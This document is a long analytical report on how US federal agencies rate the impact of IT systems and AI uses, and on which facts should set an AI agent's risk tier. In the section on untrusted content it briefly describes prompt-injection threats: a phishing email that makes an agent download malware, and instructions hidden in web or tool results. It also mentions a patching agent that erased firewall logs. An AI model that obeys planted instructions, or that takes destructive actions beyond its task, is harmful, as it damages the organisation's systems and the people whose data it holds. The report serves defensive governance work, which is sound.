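Federal agencies now also have to sort their uses of AI by impact. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set the test in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or people's rights, safety or access to government services.

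The memo lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including traffic control systems, decisions about benefits, and pre-employment screening. Each high-impact use requires seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the AI
- monitoring for adverse effects
- training for the people who operate it
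- suitable human oversight
- human review and a chance to appeal for people whom its decisions harm
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

The memo does not specify how much weight an output must carry to be "a principal basis" for a decision. OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, which counts against OPM's reliance on human review in its advice on hiring tools. But OPM can point to OMB's footnote accepting that AI may contribute to a process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the outcome. An agency could therefore defend classifying many tools as high-impact or not. Agent B's classification, like its integrity rating, depends on how much staff rely on its summaries, which its manager can determine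 only by watching how they work.

OMB's presumption is also weaker than it looks. It applies to listed uses only when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an owner who denies that it does can argue that the presumption never applied. Under a stricter part of the memo, an official who decides that a use in a listed category is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. But the chief AI officer, who may overrule the decision, does not have to approve it. The independent reviewer becomes involved only after the agency has accepted that the use is high-impact.

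Agents that read sensitive data can also end up in too low a tier because OMB's account of AI risk leaves out the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that agencies put into a model. Agent B could therefore fall outside the high-impact class, even though the hidden addresses in its files give it a High security rating. The AI test mainly covers task impact and the security rating mainly covers data sensitivity, so agencies should never skip one because an agent scored low on the other.

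There are two more ways to avoid the minimum practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular use if it would increase risk overall or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must decide on each waiver personally and in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. It is much less work for an owner to argue that a use was never high-impact.

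This makes the number of waivers a poor measure of compliance. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, compared the plans of four agencies. The Department of Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency expected to give no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had given any, but they were not yet required to, because Langevin wrote in March 2026, shortly before OMB's deadline for publishing waivers.

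An agency may have no waivers because it follows every practice, or because it has kept the difficult uses out of the high-impact class. A low count of high-impact uses is ambiguous in the same way. In 2007 the FAA rated none of its air traffic systems High, but that did not mean it could safely lose them.

Langevin expects agencies to apply the memo unevenly because OMB leaves them a lot of discretion and they differ widely in staff and expertise. Some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties. She also cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the required inventory of AI uses, even though they demonstrably used machine learning. That study covered earlier rules, but it suggests that some agencies would have NARA's problem, since they can't put an AI system in the right class if it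 isn't on their list.

### Which remedies would have helped the FAA?

The most obvious remedy is to have someone other than the system's owner set the rating. Something like this worked at the FAA. Its air traffic systems stayed below High through a decade of criticism from auditors, until the agency overruled its programme managers in 2017 and moved 50 systems up. It isn't clear what persuaded the FAA to act.

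Independent review helps only if the reviewer does it. The department's policy required its chief information security officer to carry out yearly reviews that included checking whether systems had appropriate impact levels. DOT OIG's *FISMA 2018* (2019) reports that the officer's colleagues had not done these reviews. They had held different ones instead, and as evidence they produced items such as sign-in sheets from meetings. Independent raters can also make mistakes, because they know the system less well and do not pay for the controls. They may have made such mistakes with some of the 11 systems that escaped the High rating.

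The department also tried default ratings, with mixed results. A 2007 draft policy required a High rating for systems that support critical infrastructure, but DOT OIG found that it changed little at the FAA. A year later, the department still had not finalised its risk categorisation policy.

Compliance was much better with another rule, a departmental policy that required a confidentiality rating of at least Moderate for any system with personally identifiable information. In 2006 the auditors found that 28 of 100 such systems were rated Low or unrated. In 2007 only 11 of 110 were rated Low. The FAA was still resisting High ratings for air traffic control, but only one of its 47 systems with personally identifiable information was rated Low.

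The two rules differed in several ways that could explain this. The rule on personal data was in force, while the other was a draft. Anyone can check whether a system holds names and social security numbers, but people may disagree about whether it "supports critical infrastructure". And a Moderate rating for confidentiality adds no burden if the system is already Moderate overall. People are therefore more likely to follow a default tier for AI agents if it depends on plain facts, such as whether an agent can release a payment, than if it depends on someone's view of how important the agent is.

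The FAA's 2017 decision in effect set default ratings, and owners who wanted lower ones had to persuade a board. That may be why most of the ratings survived. Under OMB's memo, by contrast, an official can make an exception and report it afterwards. An organisation that wants its defaults to hold should require approval for any exception from someone who is not responsible for the agent's budget or deadlines, and should keep the agent in the higher tier until that person decides. If the agent stays in the lower tier during the dispute, its owner benefits from prolonging it.

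Publishing reasons seems to be a weaker remedy by itself. DOT OIG published the FAA's argument about overlapping systems and a rebuttal in 2007, and the ratings stayed below High for another ten years. But the other remedies depend on written reasons, because a reviewer can't test an argument that nobody wrote down, as the auditors at TVA discovered. This makes OMB's requirement to publish a summary of each exception useful. Security is a fair objection to publishing details of air traffic control, but it would rarely justify secrecy about why an agency thinks a tool for summarising case files is low-impact.

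Appeals correct some errors but can introduce others. At the FAA, the appeals came from owners who wanted lower ratings. When only owners appeal, a rating can be lowered or left alone, so over time appeals will push ratings down. OMB's memo lets people appeal a decision that AI helped to make, but gives them no right to challenge the AI's classification. A fairer process would also let security staff, auditors and representatives of the people at risk argue for a higher tier. For Agent B, the representative could be an organisation that supports victims of domestic violence.

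None of these remedies changes who pays for the controls. The FAA accepted High ratings for 45 systems and then fell behind on the controls, partly because it lacked money. If the benefits agency centrally ran and paid for one approval service and one logging system for all its Tier 3 agents, the manager of Agent C would save much less by arguing for Tier 2.

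## Why can a system meet its tier's requirements and still be unsafe?

The benefits agency could put Agent C, which changes bank details and releases payments, in the right tier and record every control for that tier as complete, and claimants' money could still go to strangers. This is usually called checkbox compliance, which means meeting the documented requirements without achieving the protection they are meant to provide.

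A system can meet its tier's requirements and still be unsafe in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. A control may exist on paper but not in the system, it may be in the system but not work, or it may work as designed but not address the real threat. For example, reading more documents won't reveal a broken email filter, and repairing the filter won't help if attackers don't use email.

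Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors have to determine whether an agency's controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome. Each of the three failures means that a control doesn't pass one of these tests, so the official method already covers them all, though in practice assessors can easily stop after the first test.

### Controls that exist only on paper

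After the FAA moved dozens of air traffic systems up to High, DOT OIG checked whether the agency had implemented the stricter controls. Between October 2024 and January 2026, its auditors reviewed the documentation for all 45 High systems and interviewed officials, according to FedScoop. They counted 16,245 required controls, an average of 361 per system. The FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of them (11.3%), or about 41 per system, HSToday reports.

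According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, 38 of the 45 systems lacked updated documentation for required High controls. Many records listed a control as planned or not implemented, or omitted it, and a careful reader could see those gaps. The FAA had marked other controls as implemented although they did not meet the requirements. Those entries were more dangerous because an official deciding whether to accept a system's risk would have counted the controls as protection.

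The 11.3% comes from the FAA's own records, so it is only a rough estimate of the share of controls that were missing. The true share would be higher if the records contained false entries that the auditors didn't catch. It may also be lower, because outdated records may have left out controls that staff had since put in place. A review of documents also can't show that the other 14,409 controls work.

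For 15 of the systems, the FAA had chosen controls from Revision 4 of NIST's catalogue, although Revision 5 came out in 2020 and OMB gives agencies a year to adopt new NIST standards. Revision 5 added a family of controls for supply chain risk, so a system could satisfy every item on its old list and still lack controls from that family. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also late. Its Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) found that the agency should have added the new family to its security plans by December 2021 but still had not finished in July 2025.

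FDD's *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, disputes the FAA's explanation that funding and technical limits caused the gaps. It points out that the auditors found systems on an outdated standard as well as controls that the FAA had failed to deploy. The objection is partly right, because updating a list of required controls takes staff time but no new equipment. But owners who can't pay for a control have little reason to add it to the list quickly. The FAA has promised to carry out all the auditors' recommendations by 31 December 2026.

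The FAA also tracked known vulnerabilities in an internal tool and copied them by hand into the department's official system. The official record was missing vulnerabilities for every automation, communication, navigation and weather system, and for 14 of the 17 surveillance systems. A team that runs AI agents could easily end up with faults that are listed in its own issue tracker but missing from the central register.

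A system's actual access can also differ from the access that was approved. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examined the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. In early 2025 the bureau gave an employee on the Treasury's DOGE team, part of the Trump administration's efficiency drive, access to view and copy data in three payment systems. By mistake, it also temporarily let the employee create, change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence that anyone had changed data. Its auditors compared the access that officials had approved with the privileges on the accounts themselves, and an organisation should check its agents in the same way. If Agent B is approved only to read data, someone should check whether its account allows anything more.

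### Controls that are present but do not work

The EPA has a data loss prevention tool, which scans outgoing messages and is supposed to block those that contain sensitive data. The agency's inspector general tested the tool by sending four emails with invented personal data from an EPA address to an outside one. EPA staff knew about the test in advance and watched it. The tool blocked one of the four emails.

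The blocked email contained obviously fake numbers, such as a social security or credit card number of all ones. Two of the others contained items such as international bank account numbers and Indian tax numbers, and staff explained that the tool was built around US standards. The failure to block the last email is harder to excuse because its attachment contained a name, a social security number and a credit card number, and the tool had blocked some of the same information in the body of the first email.

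The four emails revealed specific faults, though they are too few to estimate a failure rate. Nobody had customised the tool to recognise the data in the three emails that got through. The vendor also said that the tool would block a number only if the text contained a keyword such as "SSN", and people who leak data don't always label it. The EPA had not been checking the tool regularly, so it had no way of knowing about these faults.

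Even so, the auditors rated the EPA at Level 4 of 5, which OMB considers effective, both on the relevant metric and for its security programme as a whole. An agency at that level is supposed to measure how well its safeguards work and act on the results, which the EPA had not done for this tool. The overall rating summarises 25 metrics, so an agency can deserve a good rating even when a particular control lets most of the test data out. A manager who wants to know whether Agent B could email a hidden address to an outsider would learn more from sending a few test messages than from the rating.

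At the Treasury bureau, a similar fault led to a real disclosure. The same DOGE team employee sent unencrypted information about foreign aid payments to two associates at another agency without approval. GAO found that the bureau had not configured its security tools to identify and block such information. According to Government Executive (2026), the bureau discovered the disclosure only when it examined the employee's laptop after they had left, partly because its tools did not check for data going to other government agencies. GAO still rated the bureau's confidentiality controls as "substantially implemented".

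The requirement to keep sensitive data from leaving was sensible, but the tools the agencies installed did not meet it, even though both did what their settings specified.

Commerce Department OIG's *Lack of Basic Security Practices Hindered BIS' Continuous Monitoring Program* (2015) found that the written monitoring strategy of the department's export control bureau (BIS) complied with departmental policy and NIST guidance. But the bureau's vulnerability scans of high-impact systems had significant deficiencies, including an outdated scanning tool, which a reviewer who read only the strategy would have missed. In 2025 the inspector general simulated an attack on the bureau, which noticed nothing until the testers deliberately set off alerts, as MeriTalk reports. The Commerce Department OIG also found that the bureau did not detect or prevent the removal of fictitious sensitive data.

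### Controls that work but miss the threat

Auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the credit card industry's security standard in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The standard may not have been at fault, since some of the certified controls may have been absent or broken. To separate these explanations, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Compliance Cautions* that organisations followed a standard perfectly, then looked for security problems that would remain.

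Six researchers divided up three US standards and read them line by line, with at least three people on each. They recorded every rule that could leave an organisation insecure if followed exactly, and dropped concerns they could not agree on. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged a selection of the remaining concerns. "Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem or its effects in practice, and "plausible" means the expert had not seen it but thought it could occur elsewhere.

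| Standard | Controls | Concerns found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit card data (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The tax standard, which binds every government agency that receives tax data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is a federal example. It set out how to restore a system from backups after an attack but did not require technicians to check the backups first, so a technician who followed the procedure exactly could reinstall the attacker's software. The standard also required people to change their passwords regularly, which may have made agencies less safe because it encourages people to write the new passwords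 down near their desks.

Almost half of the concerns about the tax standard involved a section that the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's control catalogue. NIST had already updated the catalogue twice by then, but the copied rules hadn't kept up with changes in technology and advice. Rules for AI agents could become outdated even faster.

Many other problems came from vague wording. The tax standard called for a review of access policy after any "significant change", but did not define the term or name a reviewer. Read literally, it would have allowed a recruiter with no security training to do the review.

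The researchers gave priority to high-risk concerns when they chose what to show the experts, so the 73% that the experts confirmed can't be applied to all 148 concerns. The electric grid expert confirmed only one of nine concerns, and pointed out that other grid standards, which the researchers had deliberately ignored, fill some of the gaps. Still, the 35 problems confirmed in the other two standards show that an organisation can comply perfectly and remain exposed. The experts also earned their living from compliance, so they had little motive to exaggerate its faults.

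### Requirements that reward less protection

Some requirements gave organisations a reason to do less. Two parts of the credit card standard imposed extra audit checks only on companies that had installed a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring, so companies without it passed automatically. Stevens and colleagues considered this a low risk, but the same mistake could be serious with agents. If an organisation audits approval records only where a team has chosen to require approvals, the team can pass most easily by not requiring them.

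The grid expert described a similar problem. Power companies could be fined for violations they found and reported themselves, so a company that looked harder for weaknesses risked paying more in fines. If an organisation moves an agent to a stricter tier whenever the agent's team reports a near miss, the team may soon stop reporting them.

The expert also objected to tiers themselves. The grid rules divide power producers into three tiers by output, with fewer controls for smaller producers. An attacker can use public information to find the facilities in the lower tiers and exploit the gaps left by the controls they are allowed to omit. The expert therefore wanted the same controls for everyone. This was one person's view, and uniform controls would bring back the burden that tiers exist to avoid. But a low tier is safe only if an attacker gains little by breaking into its agents. If Agent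 A shared an account with Agent C, Agent A would be the obvious way for an attacker to reach that account.

### The government's case against checklists

Since 2025 three parts of the US government have cited problems like these as reasons to change their rules.

In September 2025, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced a replacement for its risk management process (Department of War, 2025). It criticised the old process for relying too heavily on "static checklists" and manual work. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, with stress tests before a system becomes fully operational and automated monitoring afterwards. Its principles include identifying the controls that matter most and testing systems against realistic threats. These aims are sensible but not entirely new. Price (2025) argues in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security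 Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that the key to making the new process work was already in NIST's original framework.

In January 2026 OMB withdrew a rule requiring software suppliers to attest, on a common form, that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the form was meant to standardise how agencies judged suppliers after the 2020 SolarWinds attack. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called the process unproven and burdensome and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, but each now sets its own assurance policy and can choose whether to use the form.

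A supplier's signature is weak evidence, because the supplier may be wrong about its own practices or may be lying. But OMB offered no evidence that separate policies at each agency would work better, so its complaint that the old process was "unproven" applies equally to the new one. Agencies with few security staff may ask suppliers for less.

Cloud providers used to submit a system security plan to FedRAMP. They now submit a record of the security decisions they have made, because FedRAMP wants to base certification on the outcomes of those decisions and considers plans not particularly relevant. It has also abolished the documents in which providers promised to fix known weaknesses by certain dates. According to FedRAMP, providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time, so it now asks for a list of accepted weaknesses.

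That second change makes the records more honest. An agency that sees "accepted" next to a weakness knows it has to protect itself, whereas a repair date that keeps being postponed would lead it to expect a fix. A record of decisions may also reduce the number of controls that are documented but not implemented. It won't necessarily reveal broken controls, since a provider can record its decision to install a filter without testing the filter. FedRAMP also wants providers to fill in these records automatically from real-world data where possible, which would help more if the data include test results.

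### What baselines are still good for

Baselines set a minimum, which some organisations exceed. In New York City, a committee reviews every request to install software, and an automatic system raises an alert when a new device joins the network. Both measures go beyond the tax standard and make up for some of its faults. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. But the grid expert had also audited facilities that did only what their standard required, and they would probably not have done more without it.

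Baselines also allow comparison. DOT OIG could count 1,836 missing controls at the FAA because a baseline listed the controls that should have been there. Some of this comparability is now being lost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes OMB's decision as a shift away from a standardised, government-wide approach. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set for individual controls and lets providers choose their own. Two certified services may therefore differ in ways an agency will notice only by reading both records closely.

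Even an outcome test needs a requirement to judge the result against. The EPA's auditors could call three leaked emails a failure, not just a product limitation, because NIST's catalogue and the EPA's own rules required the agency to protect data in transit.

There is not yet good evidence that rules based on outcomes produce better security. The Defense Department announced its new process without any results. FedRAMP has not started enforcing its new rules. OMB's change is less than a year old and still lets agencies ask suppliers for paperwork, so it was not really a move to outcomes. A fair comparison would need the same measure before and after a reform, such as the share of simulated attacks an agency detects. Counting real breaches would be less useful, because serious ones are rare and an agency that can't detect attacks will report few of them.

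The audits support the narrower conclusion that testing a control finds faults that reading about it misses. An organisation can therefore keep each tier's baseline list of required controls and add tests for the few that prevent the worst harm.

### "A person reviews each payment"

Suppose the Tier 3 rules for Agent C require a person to review each payment. The agency could report full compliance with this strict-sounding rule and still fail in all three ways.

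Some payments might skip the required review. Perhaps a developer let payments under $200 go through automatically during a backlog and never changed the setting back, or a second route to the payment system bypasses the review queue. The policy would still be in force, and the register would still list the review as "implemented". To check, the agency could match every payment in its accounts to a named officer's approval, recorded before the payment was released. Any payment without a match is a fault, even if the money went to the right person.

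Even if every payment has an approval, the review may not work. The officer may see only Agent C's own summary of the case, or have 300 payments to clear before lunch. A high approval rate could mean that officers are careless or that the payments are good. To find out, the agency should put some invented bad payments into the queue and count how many the officers stop, with a block later in the process so that no money can leave. The fakes have to be realistic, because rejecting a payment of $9,999,999 to "Test Person" shows little about an officer's review, just as catching a card number made of ones showed little about the EPA's filter.

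Even careful officers could approve a fraudulent payment if the record they check it against is already wrong. Suppose a fraudster writes to the agency in a claimant's name, and Agent C changes the bank details on file. When the next payment comes up for review, the officer compares the name, amount and account number with the record, and everything matches. More officers or a slower queue would not help. The review also can't catch a payment that Agent C wrongly fails to make, because that payment never reaches the queue.

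A better requirement would cover the change of bank details as well as the payment. For example, a payments officer could confirm each change with the claimant, using contact details the agency held before the request, and the payment system could block payments to the new account until then. To find missing payments, the agency could compare the people who are due money with those it has paid. Both rules would still need tests, because a developer could switch off the block on new accounts just as easily as the original review.

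## Which facts about an agent should decide its tier?

Federal agencies rate a system by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or blocked its information. An AI agent's rating should also account for whether a stranger could redirect the agent with a few lines of text, and how many people the agent could affect before anyone notices.

Six facts should help to set an agent's tier: task impact, data sensitivity, reversibility, the agent's permissions, its exposure to untrusted content, and the number of people affected. Each should count only if someone other than the agent's owner can check it. Autonomy is a weaker candidate because an organisation should decide most of it after it knows the tier.

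### Task impact

Task impact includes the harm from anything the agent might do besides its task. The patching agent that erased the firewall logs, for example, had installed the patch correctly. Owners tend to overlook this kind of harm because they think only of the task going wrong, such as a clumsy summary or a late reply. A better method is to list the most harmful things the agent's tools would let it do, pick the worst credible one, and rate it on the federal scale without giving credit for staff review or other safeguards.

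The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests two useful questions. One is how much error the field can tolerate, which is less for financial transactions than for summaries of internal meetings. The other is how many business processes depend on the agent, and how critical they are. The second question can identify a high-risk agent whose own output looks harmless. In one of the framework's examples, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small later in the supply chain.

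### Data sensitivity

An organisation should judge data sensitivity by the most sensitive item the agent's account can open, even if the task never requires it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has three levels: public or non-sensitive data, internal or confidential data, and regulated or "crown-jewel" data. An organisation that already labels its records can apply these levels quickly.

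Labels on individual records can understate the risk, because an agent can combine records and carry information from one job to the next. IMDA treats persistent memory as an extra risk when an agent handles sensitive data. ARC gives separate scores to memory, aggregation and the routes by which data can leave. Assessors could cover most of this more simply by asking what a person would learn from everything the agent can open or remember.

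### Reversibility

IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It also notes that a change becomes harder to undo once it creates an obligation, such as a contract.

IMDA describes this factor only in terms of changes to data and systems, but it should also cover disclosures. Agent B, which summarises case files, cannot change them, but it could leak an address, which is probably the least reversible harm that any of the benefits agency's agents could do.

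Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences, though the two are easy to confuse. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and access requests were rated low-severity and fully reversible, so the agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Staff can reset a password again, but an impostor who requested the first reset may already have copied the whole mailbox, which neither a second reset nor an audit a week later can undo.

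The agency can measure reversibility by undoing the action in a test, recording how long that takes and what it costs, and then asking what harm could happen in the meantime. Agent C changes bank details and releases payments, so the agency might restore the correct details in a minute but never recover money already sent.

### Permissions

An agent's permissions are everything that its accounts and tools let it do. IMDA calls this the "action-space". It distinguishes agents by whether they can reach internal or external systems or only a sandbox, and by whether they can write or only read. A "computer use" agent, which operates a screen and keyboard as a person would, has an especially large action-space because it isn't limited to a short list of tools.

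An agent's job description is a poor guide to its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, though it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Neither job sounds dangerous, so an assessor should read the permissions from the live accounts, where the mistake at the Treasury's payments bureau would have been visible.

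Permissions that an agent can borrow from other agents should also count towards its tier. If Agent B can ask Agent C to do something, Agent B effectively holds some of Agent C's permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent a bank deploys, which would include what a second agent may do on that agent's behalf. It is a working draft from a group that includes the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons.

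### Exposure to untrusted content

An agent is exposed to untrusted content if it will read text written by people the organisation has no reason to trust. This exposure is the main consideration that agents add to the federal approach. An ordinary records system only stores a claimant's letter. A language model receives both the letter and its own instructions as text, so it may treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction. Data therefore matters both because it may need protection and because the agent may follow instructions in it.

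The same data can rank in opposite ways in the two roles. Public web pages need no secrecy, so they get the lowest confidentiality rating. But they are among the least trustworthy sources of instructions because anyone can publish them.

The six agencies warn that a phishing email could contain a prompt that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Hostile text can also reach the agent through web search results or its own tools, which may return instructions to the model. A persuasive description also makes an agent more likely to choose a tool.

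Measuring exposure means listing everything the agent reads and identifying who can write to each source. Internally stored files can still contain untrusted text. Agent B's case files are on the agency's own servers, but claimants, landlords and former partners wrote many of the letters in them. For complicated systems, IMDA recommends "taint tracing", which means mapping the workflows to see where untrusted data can travel. Such a map might show that Agent B reads the folder where Agent A saves its drafts, and so could receive an instruction from a web page that Agent B never visited.

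It makes sense to include exposure in an agent's tier, although exposure affects how likely harm is and the federal impact rating deliberately leaves likelihood out. An agency can establish whether a stranger is able to plant an instruction, even if it can't estimate the chance that someone will.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* combines exposure with two of the other facts. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

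- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Agent A reads untrusted pages, but it has no private data and cannot send its drafts. Agent B has the first two properties and breaks the rule unless its summaries go only to staff. Agent C has all three and breaks the rule. The rule is a quick, useful check, but it addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection, and an agent that satisfies it can still misread a file.

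### Number of people affected

The relevant number is how many people one fault could reach before someone stops it. ARC calls this the "blast radius" and scores it low if harm is limited to a single user or small scope, medium if it reaches a team or department, and high if it is enterprise-wide or public-facing. An organisation can get a more exact figure by multiplying the agent's maximum speed by the longest possible time before a person or an automatic limit intervenes. If Agent C has to stop after 50 payments and wait for someone to restart it, one fault could misdirect up to 50 payments. That cap is a safeguard, so the agency should rate the agent on how many people a fault could reach without it, which might be every claimant.

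The count should also include other agents that share a component. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. They warn that a compromised tool or overly broad credentials on such a platform would affect every agent at once, but would not appear in any single agent's assessment.

An agent's tier should be raised if it could endanger many people. But the tier should never be lowered because only a few people are at risk, since even one leaked address could get someone killed.

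The six facts give quite different pictures of the three agents:

| Fact | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task impact | Poor drafts | Misleading summaries, or an address in the wrong one | Payments to the wrong people |
| Data sensitivity | Public pages | Hidden addresses | Bank details |
| Reversibility | Staff can delete a draft | Nobody can take back a leaked address | The agency can pay again but may not recover the money |
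| Permissions | Read the web, write to one folder | Read case files, write summaries | Change records, release payments |
| Untrusted content | Web pages | Letters in case files | Claimants' messages |
| People one fault could reach | Readers of an uncorrected draft | Anyone named in the files | Every claimant |

### Autonomy as a cause of risk and as a limit

Autonomy causes confusion because it is both a source of risk and something that oversight can reduce. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The essay sets out five levels, named after the role that remains for the user:

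| Level | User's role | How the work is shared | Agent C at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | An officer makes the change, and the agent finds the right record |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The officer takes the disputed cases and the agent the simple ones |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks the officer how to treat an unclear message |
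| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent or credentials | The agent prepares each payment and the officer approves it |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent pays, and the officer reads the log |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Autonomy is also separate from what the essay calls "agency", which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might have high autonomy, running all day without supervision, but it could do little harm.

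That example is a problem for schemes that use autonomy as an input. ARC puts every Level 5 agent in its highest tier, so the unsupervised calculator would get the same tier as an agent that moves money. Agent A would probably end up there too because it runs unattended. Yet on their own scale, which runs from T0 (lowest) to T4, Hsu and colleagues assign T0 to a research tool that drafts summaries for an analyst to publish. Agent A does much the same job. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about its autonomy, since one might rate it high because it runs unattended and the other low because a person acts on its work.

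Using autonomy to set an agent's tier can also be circular, like OPM's advice on hiring tools. If Agent C's manager promises that an officer will approve every payment, the agent scores low on autonomy, and a lower tier might then let the manager drop those approvals. ARC limits this problem because a high score on any other dimension keeps an agent in the top tier. A scheme that let low autonomy offset other risks would lack this protection.

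Other schemes treat autonomy as a result of the assessment. Dayos scores a type of request, and the resulting tier determines how much the agent may do alone. The essay proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and environment. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make harm more likely, and also tells organisations to limit it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, it recommends choosing the level of autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is.

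IMDA can do both without contradiction because its idea of autonomy combines the agent's freedom to choose its own steps with how much people are involved. Freedom to choose steps makes behaviour less predictable, but some tasks need it. An agent investigating suspected fraud has to follow whatever it finds, whereas Agent C could follow a fixed procedure. Where the task requires this freedom, it is a fact about the deployment and should count towards a higher tier. Human involvement is a form of oversight, so the tier should determine it.

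A team's request for more autonomy can still be a good reason to examine a proposal more closely, as long as the autonomy the organisation grants depends on the result. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at low levels get a light review, while specialists review those at higher levels and test them where appropriate. Before MSD enables the highest levels, it plans to have software that enforces its policies while agents run.

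Measuring autonomy is harder than defining it. The Knight essay suggests an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it Level 4 help, such as approvals, then Level 3 help, and so on until it reaches that rate. The essay only sketches this method and reports no results. A low autonomy level could mean either that the designers built in approvals or that the agent isn't good enough to work alone. If the limit is the agent's ability, it may disappear with the next model.

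Autonomy can also grow without anyone redesigning the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent can do a lot of damage in a minute, but it is easy to get from a log and compare with a limit.

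### What the main schemes use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and its partners released the six agencies' guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance distinguishes moderate-stakes from high-stakes actions but does not sort whole deployments into tiers. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and it reports no tests of its recommendations.

Singapore announced the first version of its framework at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May, was updated in June, and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA lists five factors that affect the severity of harm and five that affect its likelihood, with access to external systems on both lists, but leaves each organisation to design its own tiers. The company cases show that firms can use such factors, but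 they provide little information about safety. For example, Dayos reports that its agent saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA's account gives no error rate.

Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published ARC in July 2026. It is the only one of the three with ready-made tiers. Tier 1 calls for controls such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 can require outside validation and board approval.

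| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task impact | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the scope of decisions and actions |
| Data sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted content | Discussed as a threat | Yes, through external systems | No |
| Number of people | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |
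| Autonomy | Mainly a result | Both | Input |
| Tiers | None for deployments | None of its own | Three |
| Testing | None reported | Company cases | Illustrative scores |

None of the three offers evidence that its factors predict which agents cause harm. They agree on data sensitivity, reversibility and permissions, which is mildly reassuring, but they draw on much of the same earlier work.

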